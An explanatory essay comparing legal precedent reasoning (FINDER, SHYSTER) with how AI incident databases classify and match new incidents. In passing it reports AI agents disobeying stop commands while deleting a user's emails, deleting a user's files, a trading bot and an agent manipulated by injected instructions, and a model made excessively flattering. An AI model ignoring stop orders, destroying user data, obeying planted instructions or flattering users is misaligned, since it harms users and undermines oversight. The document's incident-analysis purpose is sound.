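# Judging New AI Incidents by Their Nearest Past Cases, and the Limits of Deciding Like Cases Alike

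## AI incidents, precedent and the nearest-case method

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or nearly causes it. Several organisations collect incident reports, and anyone judging a new incident can find the most similar one on file and treat the new one the same way. Courts in common-law countries reason from earlier decisions in a related way, and since the 1970s a few researchers in law and computing have tried to do this by calculation. One result was SHYSTER, a 1993 program that gave legal advice by measuring the distance between a new dispute and those courts had already decided.

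According to an entry of 9 November 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave Anthropic's AI model Claude a routine editing task, and Claude deleted his syllabus and a year's worth of lecture notes. The files were recoverable. The nearest-case method compares this failure with the past ones it most resembles. One candidate is a February 2026 event that Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists as Incident 1542, in which an AI agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, and carried on despite commands to stop. In both events, an AI system with access to a person's files set about deleting them, but Yue's agent disobeyed an order to stop, while Claude made a mistake in a routine task. How close the two cases seem therefore depends on whether the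 reader is more worried about lost property or about systems that ignore their users.

### Incidents, hazards and records

Atherton's list comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection curated by human editors. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the database's working definition of an incident as any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Near harm includes events such as Uber's autonomous cars running red lights, where only luck or other people's reactions prevented a crash. The AIID uses a separate term, "issue", for harm that has yet to happen or come to light, and its editors plan to align this term with "hazard".

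The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that gathers news stories automatically and uses AI to write the summaries and the reasons for each label. It defines a "hazard" as an event in which the development or use of an AI system could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. The AIID draws the boundary slightly differently. When AI-driven attacks on two Greek ministries failed in late 2026, the OECD monitor classified them as a hazard because defenders had stopped them in time. Under the AIID's wording, the same attacks could well count as a near harm, and therefore as an incident. The OECD's hazards also include plain warnings, such as Elon Musk's remarks that AI might drive humanity extinct.

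An incident record is a database entry for one incident, containing its news reports, a description and any labels that editors or software have attached. Those labels usually come from a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories. Here, a label is the counterpart of a court's decision, the result that might be carried over from an old case to a new one.

The two collections differ greatly in size. On 3 December 2026 the OECD's monitor held about 19,565 incidents and hazards, some 630 more than three weeks before. The AIID's editors added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026. In late September the newest entry on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was Incident 1697, with a report numbered 7977. These serial numbers indicate the database's scale but are not published totals. Neither collection's size shows how often AI systems cause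 harm. Atherton explains that one large cluster in the summer batch, on manipulated media in Kosovo, arose because he went looking for older local coverage there. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, add that databases built from news catch only a fraction of harms and favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. They also found that a single AIID record can stand for hundreds of instances of harm. A search for the nearest past case therefore covers only events that the press reported and that an editor or a news crawler then picked up.

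### The judgments a new report calls for

"Treat it like the last one" can mean several things, because a new incident report raises several questions and the similarities that matter differ from question to question.

Somebody must first decide whether the event is an incident. The OECD's software classified the deletion of Baude's notes as one, counting it as a real harm even though he could get the files back. A stricter reader might have called it a near miss.

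Editors must then decide whether the database already holds the event. Paeth and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record one long incident or a separate one for every family. For repeated failures, the AIID has proposed the term "variant", meaning an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known one. In practice, editors' choices vary with the reporting. Two American police officers who used the same brand of licence-plate reader to track women they knew have separate records (Incidents 1690 and 1697), while Waymo robotaxis that drove into closed construction zones in Arizona and California share one (Incident 1547).

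Classification by kind is looser, since events of one kind need not share a cause or even a type of AI system. Software has also begun to take over this part of the work. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system in which language models sort AIID reports along five taxonomies. Incidents of the same kind can differ widely in severity, though. The group in which Atherton put the attempt on Yue's emails also contains a ransomware operation run by a language model and a theft in which a user took $200,000 in crypto tokens by giving an AI trading bot instructions in Morse code. A regulator who copied a severity rating from one member of that group to another would often get it wrong.

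Last, someone has to work out who should respond, and how. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the largest general-purpose models to report to the EU's AI Office. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a handful of frontier developers and cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. Companies also have their own rules. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) covers one that OpenAI introduced in September 2026 while disclosing six more incidents. The duty to respond therefore depends on who built the system, where it ran and what legal category it belongs to. Two failures that look identical can differ on all of these, so a measure of likeness that works well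 for spotting duplicates may be a poor guide to who should respond.

### Precedent

Courts have a much older practice of treating new cases like past ones, and in common-law countries such as England, Australia and the United States it has the force of law. Under the doctrine of precedent, a court's decision settles the dispute and also becomes part of the law, which lower courts in the same jurisdiction must follow. Judges may find a decision from another jurisdiction persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

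The *ratio decidendi*, Latin for "the reason for the decision", is the rule or line of reasoning on which a judgment rests, and it binds later courts. Remarks that the judge did not need in order to reach the result are not binding. Lawyers disagree about how to identify the ratio in a judgment. Their theories appear later, alongside the ways courts reason from precedent without measuring anything.

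A judge who does not want to follow an earlier decision can sometimes distinguish it by pointing to a legally relevant difference between the cases. In the English case *Bridges v Hawkesworth* (1851), a man found banknotes on the floor of the public part of a shop, and the court let him keep them against the shopkeeper's claim. In *Corporation of London v Appleyard* (1963), workmen found banknotes in a safe built into a cellar wall, and they lost because an owner or lawful occupier of land has the better claim to things attached to it. The two decisions are compatible, so a judge faced with a third find of banknotes can follow one and distinguish the other, depending on whether the notes lay loose in the building or were in something attached to it. The fact that both earlier finds were banknotes has no bearing on the outcome.

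In *Legal Reasoning*, Tyree, Greenleaf and Mowbray give two reasons for the doctrine of precedent. One is certainty, because once a court has filled a gap in the law, people can rely on the answer. The other, which they consider more fundamental, is fairness. They quote a leading textbook for the principle that "like cases should be decided alike", though this principle does not specify what makes two cases alike.

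### The nearest-neighbour rule

Statisticians have a rule that sounds much the same. To classify a new item, find the most similar item whose class is already known and give the new one the same class. Cunningham and Delany (2007), in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*, break it into two stages: finding the neighbours, then using them to settle the class. For the first stage each item needs a description as a list of features, and each feature needs a weight. The distance between a new item *q* and a stored item *x* is then

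d(q, x) = Σ wᵢ · δ(qᵢ, xᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i and, for yes-or-no features, δ is 0 if the two items agree on that feature and 1 if they differ. In words, add up the weights of the features on which the items disagree. At the second stage one can copy the class of the single nearest item, or take several neighbours and go with the majority, perhaps counting the closer ones for more.

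The nearest-neighbour rule rests on the premise that items close together probably share a class. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed that, given this premise, as the number of stored items grows without limit, the rule makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible rule based on full knowledge of the probabilities.

Davenport and Romberg (2017) explain that with enough stored items, the nearest one lies almost exactly where the new one does, so its class is in effect a second draw from the same odds. Suppose that nine in ten incidents of some exact description deserve the label "serious". The best possible rule is to label every such incident "serious", which is wrong one time in ten. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of one past incident, so it is wrong whenever the past incident and the new one deserve different labels. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1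 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, which is slightly less than twice the best rule's error rate.

This is a strong result for such a crude method, but it applies only in the limit, as the number of stored items grows indefinitely. It also assumes that stored and new items are drawn at random from the same source, and that the odds change smoothly from one point to the next. A small collection may hold nothing close to the new item, but the rule will still return a nearest neighbour.

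### Tyree's link

Alan Tyree of the University of Sydney saw that the legal maxim of deciding like cases alike could be combined with the statisticians' nearest-neighbour rule. If the doctrine of precedent exists to serve that maxim, and if likeness can be measured, then measuring it can identify which precedent to follow. He and his colleagues built this idea into FINDER, a program for disputes between the finder of a lost object and the person on whose land it was found. They chose this area of law because it was small and consisted entirely of decided cases, which were notoriously hard to reconcile.

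FINDER held eight cases, each described by yes-or-no answers on ten attributes, such as whether the object was attached to the land. Tyree and colleagues computed the weights instead of asking an expert to set them. Each attribute's weight was 1/(p − p²), where p is the share of the eight cases with a "yes". An attribute that splits the cases four against four gets a weight of 4, and one where a single case differs from the other seven gets about 9.1. They reasoned that an expert who lists an attribute that hardly ever varies must have had a special reason for including it. The later discussion of weights covers whether this is a sound way to find out what matters legally.

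Given a new dispute, the program finds the nearest case and predicts the same outcome. It then finds the nearest case with the opposite outcome, as the best argument for the other side, and lists the differences that might distinguish it. Tyree and colleagues tried this on *Parker v British Airways* (1982), where a passenger found a gold bracelet on the floor of an airport lounge. FINDER selected *Bridges*, the case of the banknotes on the shop floor, and predicted that the passenger would win. For the other side it returned *Appleyard*, which it distinguished partly because the object there was hidden and attached to the building. The English Court of Appeal also relied on *Bridges* and found for the passenger. But the judges had considered an argument that *Bridges* was wrong and that they should overrule it, a possibility FINDER could not raise.

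Some evidence suggests that FINDER's distances capture what lawyers mean by likeness. Four law students who had no part in building the program ranked pairs of the eight textbook cases by similarity. Their rankings correlated with FINDER's at between 0.63 and 0.88, about as closely as they did with one another's (0.65 to 0.90). But the test was very small, and legal training presumably teaches people to notice the same things.

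The statistical support is weaker. Tyree and colleagues cite Cover and Hart and call the stability of the rule "reassuring", since they had no idea how finders cases are distributed. But the theorem does not apply to eight cases that textbook writers chose for their importance, because they are neither numerous nor a random sample. FINDER's main justification was legal. Once a lawyer accepts that *Bridges* is the closest case, the doctrine of precedent gives a reason to follow it, however few cases there are. There is no such duty to follow an AI incident record. The label on Baude's lost notes is the output of a language model, and the labels in the AIID are its editors' classifications. For AI incidents, the method must therefore be justified by the statistical premise or by fairness alone.

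Ejan Mackaay and Pierre Robillard used the nearest-neighbour rule to predict judicial decisions in 1974, three years before Tyree published his analysis of the finders cases. A working program, FINDER, followed in the 1980s. Tyree, in *FINDER*, says it gave its reasons in the form of a legal opinion. James Popple then expanded and generalised it into SHYSTER in a doctoral thesis at the Australian National University. FINDER covered one area of law, whereas SHYSTER let a legal expert specify any area of case law in a purpose-built language, then calculated the weights and distances itself. Popple (1993), in *SHYSTER*, aimed to produce useful advice and did not claim that lawyers choose their cases this way. After tests in four areas of law, Popple judged the program "exceptionally good" at predicting results and only "fairly good" at choosing the cases to argue from.

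## How a case is described by a fixed list of attributes

SHYSTER compares cases as rows of answers, which a legal expert has to prepare first. For each area of law, the expert names the leading cases, the questions that have mattered in them and the possible results. The expert then answers every question for every case with yes, no or unknown, and records the result the court reached. The user later answers the same questions about the new case.

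### Ten copyright cases and seven questions

*SHYSTER and the Authorization of Copyright Infringement* (Popple, 1992) works through an example from Australian law. The Copyright Act 1968 forbids people to "authorize" an infringement but doesn't define the word, so lawyers look for its meaning in past decisions. Popple acted as the legal expert himself, using a 1984 textbook and the judgments it cited.

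He picked ten leading cases because most other decisions follow one of them. In five of them, someone had engaged a band that played copyright music. The other five involved a film distributor, a company that installed a juke-box in a shop, a university with photocopiers in its library, a seller of blank cassettes, and a newspaper article about taping albums from the radio. In six cases the accused had authorized the infringement, and in three they had not. In the tenth, the court held a club liable for the infringement itself, because the musicians were its employees.

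Popple described each case by the answers to seven questions. The table gives those answers for four of the ten cases and for *Jain*, a later dispute over unlicensed music in a tavern, which he used as the new case. *Bradford* was about music at a city corporation's baths, *Mellor* was about bands that the Australian Broadcasting Commission had hired, *Fairfax* was about the newspaper article, and *Miles* was about a dance at the club.

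| Question | *Bradford* | *Mellor* | *Fairfax* | *Miles* | *Jain* (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the infringer an employee of the accused? | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Was the infringer an independent contractor to the accused? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Did the accused sell or hire out the means of infringing? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Could the accused have prevented the infringement? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
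| Did the accused take reasonable steps to avoid it? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Did the accused know of it, or have reason to expect it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did incitement by the accused help to cause it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Authorized | Authorized | Not authorized | Liable | To be predicted |

Some of these answers took considerable judgment. In *Bradford*, the corporation claimed to have told its musical director to warn the musicians not to play copyright songs. The judge doubted that the warning reached them, so the row has a "no" for reasonable steps. In *Miles*, the "yes" for employment rests on the judge's view that the club controlled the performance closely enough to make the musicians its servants.

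A user with a new case has to settle points like these before the program can help. Popple admits that "reasonable steps" is open to interpretation, and suggests either giving it its own case base or warning the user that the result depends on that answer. He also argues that separating facts from legal conclusions is hard for anyone who works with case law, with or without a computer, and he leaves that task to the expert.

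The rows for *Bradford* and *Mellor* are identical, but the broadcaster in *Mellor* had not infringed anyone's rights, because the music publishers' pamphlets had invited free public performance. None of the seven questions covers consent. The omission suits Popple's purpose, which was only to determine whether the accused had authorized the performance, and in both cases the court held that they had. But anyone who used the same rows to predict who would win the lawsuit could be wrong.

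The answer to whether the accused took reasonable steps is "no" in all ten cases. Popple thought that a dispute in which the accused had taken such steps would be unlikely to reach a reported judgment. He kept the question because judges consistently ask it. It doesn't distinguish the ten cases from one another, but a "yes" would distinguish a new case from all of them.

An attribute can also be marked "unknown". For one of the band cases, against a league club, Popple marked as unknown both whether the musicians were employees and whether they were contractors. SHYSTER keeps a separate count of how much these unknowns could change a comparison, instead of treating them as a "no".

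Another lawyer might have chosen different questions, or answered the same ones differently. Popple planned to have several experts specify the same area of law and to check whether their versions worked alike. Researchers on AI incidents have since run similar small-scale comparisons.

### Who describes an AI incident, and how

The AIID has no single official list of questions. McGregor (2021) explained in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that reasonable people can have good grounds for classifying the same incident differently, so the database hosts several taxonomies. According to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the taxonomies differ mainly in whether they describe what harm an incident caused or why it happened.

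The list most like SHYSTER's covers harm and comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Georgetown students classified incidents for the first edition. AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* describes each field of the second edition, for which two annotators classify each incident independently, followed by peer review and random quality checks. Many of the questions take a yes, a no or a maybe, such as whether the system could affect physical objects, whether anyone had deployed it or sold it to users, and whether its behaviour can be clearly linked to the outcome.

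The annotators use these answers to judge whether the event was an "AI harm", which under CSET's definition needs a victim, a harm, an AI system and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Many AIID incidents don't meet this definition. Of the 82 that the annotators placed in the information and communication sector, 59 did, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. CSET stopped annotating in June 2024 after nearly 300 incidents, so its annotations don't cover the AI-agent failures of 2026.

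The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) describes the causes of incidents. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor had doctoral-level researchers and engineers tag what a system was for, how its developers had built it and what went wrong technically. The annotators mark each tag "known" or "potential" and attach the news passages that support it. They can also add new tags, which makes the GMF less like SHYSTER's list. A missing tag may mean that the annotators ruled out that cause or that they never thought of it.

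When a report has little technical detail, GMF annotators look up earlier incidents in which the system had the same goal and use the methods and causes recorded there as a guide. This is sensible, but it can mislead anyone who later uses the tags to find the nearest case. For example, two translation failures may share a cause in the database only because an annotator carried it over from the first to the second.

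A language model fills in the taxonomies from MIT. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven broad areas, such as discrimination or malicious use, and 24 subdomains. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the tool originally used Claude Sonnet to summarise the news reports, list the harms and pick the categories. In a separate step, the model rated the severity of each harm from its list of harms, without the news reports, because commentary in them had led to wrong ratings.

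The severity scale now covers 13 types of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* notes that "negligible" includes incidents for which nobody reported that type of harm. The scale therefore combines "no" and "unknown", which SHYSTER treats as separate answers.

It is not quite clear how much of the AIID these labels cover. Sidhu and colleagues write that nobody has applied any of the taxonomies to the full database, but Mylius reported in April 2025 that the tool had processed all of it. Incidents added since then may explain the difference. Some records have only the machine's labels, such as the AIID's *Incident 419*, about Facebook ads that threatened election workers.

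Mengesha and colleagues let the analyst write the questions instead of using a permanent list. Their framework starts with a sentence that names who is at risk, what exposes them, what harm to count and over what period. An example is how many crashes with injury or damage self-driving cars have per million miles in a year. A language model then checks whether each incident in the AIID matches the subject and whether it matches the harm. It marks each match as true, false or indeterminate, and is instructed to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" when in doubt. By default it uses the record's title, description and named parties, not the news reports.

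The purpose also differs from SHYSTER's. Analysts estimate the total harm, treating the matching incidents as a minimum, and compare it with how widely people use the systems. They then label the trend, for example as "escalating" or "mitigating". A single incident gets no such label, so there is no result to carry over to a new case. The idea of writing new attributes for each purpose does carry over, but it requires labeling the whole database again each time.

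### One record under two taxonomies

Pittaras and McGregor illustrate their method with the AIID's Incident 72, in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian who had posted "good morning" in Arabic, after Facebook's software translated the words into Hebrew as "attack them". The table sets the GMF tags beside answers to some of CSET's questions. The CSET answers are illustrative and did not come from CSET's annotators. They apply CSET's definitions to the news passages that Pittaras and McGregor quote.

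| Taxonomy | Attribute | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal of the system | Translation |
| GMF | Methods | Neural network; distributional learning |
| GMF | Technical failures | Distributional bias; limited training data |
| CSET | Could the system affect physical objects? | No |
| CSET | Was it in use by the public? | Yes |
| CSET | Was there a clear link from the technology to the outcome? | Yes |
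| CSET | Was there tangible loss, damage or injury? | Maybe |
| CSET | Was there a violation of civil liberties? | Yes |
| CSET | Did it treat a protected group differently? | No clear evidence |
| CSET | How autonomous was the system? | Level 1 or level 3 |

The GMF row contains nothing about the arrest, and a search based on it leads to other translation failures. Pittaras and McGregor retrieve two, gender stereotypes in Google Translate and a racial slur in a Chinese app. The CSET row includes the violation of the man's liberties but not the reason the translation was wrong. The nearest case to that row could well be a wrongful arrest after a false facial-recognition match, which would involve completely different technology but also police acting on a machine's mistake.

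Annotators could disagree on two of the CSET answers. One depends on whether time in custody counts as a tangible loss. The other is the level of autonomy. Facebook's software translated the post without supervision, which fits level 1, but from the police's side it supplied information that people chose to act on, which fits level 3.

Neither row has a place for whether anyone who read Arabic checked the post before the arrest. A court or a regulator would probably want to know that early on. CSET's annotators could put it in a notes field, but a program that compares answers would skip it.

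### How far the labellers agree

If two careful people answer the same question differently, the distance between two incidents depends partly on who labelled them. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced these differences among annotators using CSET's taxonomy but did not remove them, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience.

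In a test for MIT's tracker, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently labelled ten AIID incidents. Their agreement was 0.56 on the risk levels of the EU's AI Act and only 0.31 on the severity of harm, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The scale penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Ten incidents are very few, but the severity score draws on 100 separate ratings, ten for each incident. The low severity score is worrying for anyone who hopes to copy a severity rating from an old incident to a new one, because another reviewer might have rated the old incident differently.

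Eight language models labelled the same ten incidents. On the EU risk levels, four agreed with the reviewers' settled answers less often than chance would predict. Claude Opus 4.6 then went through the models' reasoning and proposed clearer instructions. With these instructions, it matched or beat the two reviewers' level of agreement with each other on all five taxonomies.

The comparison probably makes the models look better than they are, for two reasons. The researchers measured the improvement on the same ten incidents they had used to develop the instructions, though they plan to hold some back in future. They also compared each model with the answers the reviewers had agreed on after discussion, but compared the reviewers only with each other. Each reviewer's first answers would presumably have been closer to the agreed answers than to the other reviewer's first answers.

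A model's answers can also vary between runs. Across three runs on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 was consistent 94 per cent of the time on average, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 only 69 per cent. An incident's nearest past case could therefore change from one run to the next, even if the reports stayed the same.

Mengesha and colleagues compared their model with panels of human raters on two topics. The model agreed with people slightly better than they agreed with one another on whether an incident was a full match. The scores were 0.69 against 0.56 for crashes of autonomous vehicles, and 0.81 against 0.68 for chatbots and self-harm. The model did less well on the separate answers. In the vehicle cases, people agreed with one another at 0.80 on whether a record described the right kind of harm, but with the model at only 0.51. These separate answers matter more for a nearest-case search, because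 each one counts separately toward the distance. The researchers call the test a sanity check because it had three or four raters per topic and a single run of one model.

Other studies let annotators attach several labels to an incident and measure agreement as the percentage of labels used by either annotator that were used by both. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a taxonomy for AI security incidents. Three of its authors tagged five incidents, with an average overlap of 71 per cent, and disagreed most about harm. The overlap between ChatGPT and the human coders was lower, at about 55 per cent, and the paper concludes that language models should only support human annotators.

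By 2026 that gap had closed, at least on one task. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) deals with how organisations respond to incidents. Its two annotators shared 66 per cent of their labels with each other, and 76 and 81 per cent with the model. Agreement was weak in some categories. For protections against conflicts of interest, the two annotators' agreement was only 0.17 after correction for chance.

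Together, these figures suggest that a good language model now labels incidents about as consistently as a trained person does. They don't show whether the labels are right. If a news report leaves out what went wrong inside a system, a person and a model may well make the same guess.

### Why the technical cause is so often unknown

Pittaras and McGregor found that outsiders nearly always know what a system was for and can often learn how it worked, but seldom know exactly why it failed. In their first 41 incidents, annotators marked 49 per cent of the tags "known" and the rest "potential". Each incident had on average 1.2 tags for goals, 2.4 for methods and 3.8 for technical failures. If all the goal tags were known, only about 39 per cent of the method and failure tags were. In its instructions, CSET warns annotators that they will probably lack the information to fill in the field for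 AI methods, and tells them to enter "unclear" if so.

One reason is that most records rest on news stories, and a journalist can describe an arrest or a crash without access to the software. The AI Incident Database's editors record what sources allege and, according to its editorial guide, do not rule on every factual claim. Popple had better material, and could answer the question about reasonable steps in *Bradford* because a judge had heard the corporation's account of a warning and decided whether to believe it.

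The evidence needed to establish an incident's cause is usually private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator of an agent's failure would need: logs of its activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it used. To learn why Claude deleted William Baude's lecture notes, for example, an investigator would want the commands it ran, its reasoning beforehand, the exact wording of the request and the permissions it had. Companies have little reason to publish this material, and some of it would expose users' private data.

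Reporting laws won't necessarily fill the gap. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act does not require the authorities that receive incident reports to publish them, and that the Californian and New York laws don't require public disclosure either. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes adding fields for cause and severity to those that existing databases use, but someone still has to know an incident's cause and severity to fill them in.

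Even a definite answer may do little to distinguish one incident from another. CSET's suggested entries for AI methods include decision trees and random forests but not large language models, so most agent failures of 2026 would be listed under "neural networks" or "text analytics". Sidhu and colleagues raise a similar problem, that a taxonomy of methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

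Many failures also have several causes. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends a user's private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions. The malicious page is one cause, and the developer's failure to filter what the agent reads is another. Two annotators could pick different causes and both be right.

Sometimes the developer doesn't know the cause either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company's best explanation was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may together have caused the flattery.

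## How AI incident databases find similar incidents

Before SHYSTER could look for the nearest case, someone had to answer a fixed set of questions about the new dispute. The AI incident databases mostly skip that step. Their editors read a new report and search the old records for a match, and their software compares the text of the reports directly.

### What editors do with a new report

One incident record in the AIID can hold any number of reports, such as news articles or court filings. Version 2 of the AI Incident Database's editorial guide, which Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor issued on 1 October 2026, sets out how to decide where a new report belongs. Editors first check that the report describes a specific event, and that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They then search the existing records for the people, companies, systems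 and places involved. After that they have four options:

- If the event is already on file, they attach the report to its record.
- If it is a different event with the same AI system, similar causes and similar harm, they consider making it a variant.
- If it differs meaningfully in who was involved, the system, the mechanism, the setting or the harm, they open a new incident record and link it to related ones where that helps.
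- If the report contains no qualifying event, they file it as an issue or leave it out.

An editor who can't decide should keep the report and ask for a review instead of guessing.

Later developments in an event, such as a lawsuit or a recall, belong in its original record even when they attract new coverage. In the guide's example, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates. The regulator's notice goes under the same incident as the first local news story, although the two documents may share little wording.

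Variants began as a way to save editors work. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, give the example of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The AIID had received at least nine reports about these systems, but none documented a case of mistaken identity, so editors could not yet record an incident. They could keep the reports in the database as an issue. If someone later documented a series of mistaken identifications, the first would become an incident and the rest variants of it, so editors would not have to research and classify each one from scratch.

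This is probably the closest the AIID comes to following precedent, since the work done on the first event carries over to later ones. But if nobody knows which system was involved in one of the events, or if the mechanisms differ substantially, the guide recommends linking them as related incidents instead. Claude's deletion of William Baude's lecture notes would not be a variant of the attempt on Summer Yue's emails, because a different system was involved. The guide also uses the term "similar incident" for a researcher's informal observation that two events resemble each other. Nearest-case arguments rely on this kind of resemblance, but editors may not use it as a substitute for a documented relationship.

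Events that pass the test for a variant can still get their own records if combining them would hide distinct people, places or official responses. That may be why the cases of the two police officers who tracked women with the same brand of licence-plate reader have separate records.

Some failures never become past cases. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm, but it usually isn't if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. A legal citation that an AI tool made up becomes an incident once a lawyer files it in court, but normally not if a colleague catches it in a private draft, even though the software made the same mistake.

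Paeth and colleagues describe several cases where it is hard to tell where one incident ends and the next begins. Crashes of Tesla cars can have different causes, such as sudden braking on a highway or a misread stop sign, but the reports often lack the technical detail to tell them apart. One record covers an American regulator's investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Disinformation campaigns raise the same problem. A Russian deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, has its own record, while other records cover whole operations that ran for months or years. Under the 2026 guide, a campaign and one of its episodes can have separate records if each is useful by itself, so the nearest case to a new deepfake could be a single video or an entire campaign.

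Classification practice also changes over time. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that the AIID records harms to society as incidents even when no individual victim is identifiable, as when YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. The 2026 guide classifies aggregate studies without identifiable events as issues rather than incidents. A new study much like the one about YouTube might therefore be filed separately from its closest match.

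### Comparing texts by their embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. Most systems compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and measures how nearly the two arrows point the same way:

cos(q, x) = (q · x) / (|q| × |x|)

The term q · x is the first number in q times the first in x, plus the second times the second, and so on. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in q. Arrows that point in the same direction score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. A higher score means a closer case, which is the opposite of how SHYSTER's distances worked.

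Suppose a model used only three numbers per text and gave a new report about a robotaxi blocking an ambulance the embedding (2, 1, 2). A past incident in which a robotaxi blocked a fire engine has the embedding (1, 2, 2), and one in which an AI agent deleted emails has (2, −2, 1). Each embedding has length 3, since the squares of its numbers add up to 9. To compare two embeddings, we multiply their matching numbers, add the products and divide by the product of the lengths, which is 9. The similarity to the new report is (2 + 2 + 4)/9, or 0.89, for the fire engine incident and (4 − 2 + 2)/9, or 0.44, for the email incident, so the fire engine incident is nearer. The model's training in effect settles what each number stands for and how much it counts, without anyone deciding either.

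The AIID has had a tool for finding similar incidents since 2022. Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson (2022) describe in *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* how they built it as students at Oregon State University. They used Longformer, a language model designed for long documents, to compute an embedding from roughly the first 2,000 words of each report. They then averaged the embeddings of an incident's reports to get an embedding for the incident. Anyone who pasted a text into the submission form saw the most similar incidents, and editors used the tool to check whether a new submission was already in the database.

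To test the tool, the students removed reports from the database one at a time and checked whether it matched them to their own incidents, which it did about 94 per cent of the time. The test can't include incidents with only one report, because removing that report leaves nothing to find. The tool was less accurate with short texts, and the students suspected that it gave lower scores to incidents with few reports. Averaging might explain this, because the average of twenty articles mostly reflects what they have in common, while a single article's embedding also reflects its writer's angle and choice of words. If the students are right, this is a drawback for anyone looking for the precedent to an unusual failure, which may well have attracted only one or two reports.

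### A test on 3,805 reports

Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on the same task in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*. They removed the issues from an October 2024 copy of the AIID, which left 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. They used three quarters of the reports for training, an eighth for tuning, and the remaining 475 for testing. For each test report, the software ranked the incidents by how closely their titles and descriptions matched it.

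| Method | How it compares texts | Right incident in top 3 | Right incident in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Shared keywords | 58.4% | 66.6% |
| BM25 with T5 | Keywords plus search phrases from a language model | 70.4% | 79.0% |
| quora-roberta-base | A model processes both texts together | 51.3% | 74.1% |
| ms-marco-MiniLM-L4-v2 | A model processes both texts together | 66.6% | 83.7% |
| multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1 | Embeddings | 97.4% | 98.8% |
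| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Embeddings | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| multi-qa-MiniLM-L6-cos-v1 | Embeddings | 98.2% | 99.0% |

The best model put the right incident first at least 94 per cent of the time. That follows from its average score of 0.963, which Russo and colleagues calculated by giving full credit for first place, half for second and a third for third. When the model had only the titles, it put the right incident in the top three for 77.2 per cent of reports. The length of the description made little difference.

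The gap between 58.4 and 98.2 per cent somewhat overstates what embeddings alone add, because the researchers had trained the embedding models on AIID reports, while keyword search had no such training. But training can't explain the whole gap, because the two models that process both texts together were also trained on those reports, and one of them did worse than keyword search.

The researchers also varied the amount of training data. They sorted the training reports by date and trained the best model on the earliest fifth, then on the earliest two fifths, and so on, using the same test reports each time. The right incident was in the top three for 92.1, 94.0, 88.3, 95.3 and finally 95.3 per cent of the test reports. Russo and colleagues describe this as consistent improvement, but the third step got about 27 fewer of the 475 test reports right than the second, and they do not explain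 why. The top-ten score was 97.5 per cent at both the first and last steps. The last step used as much training data as the main experiment, yet its top-three score was almost three points lower. If each figure comes from a single run, as it appears to, some of this variation may be chance. As the researchers describe it, only the training reports were in date order. A stricter test would train the model on older reports and test it on newer ones, because editors have to match new reports to past incidents.

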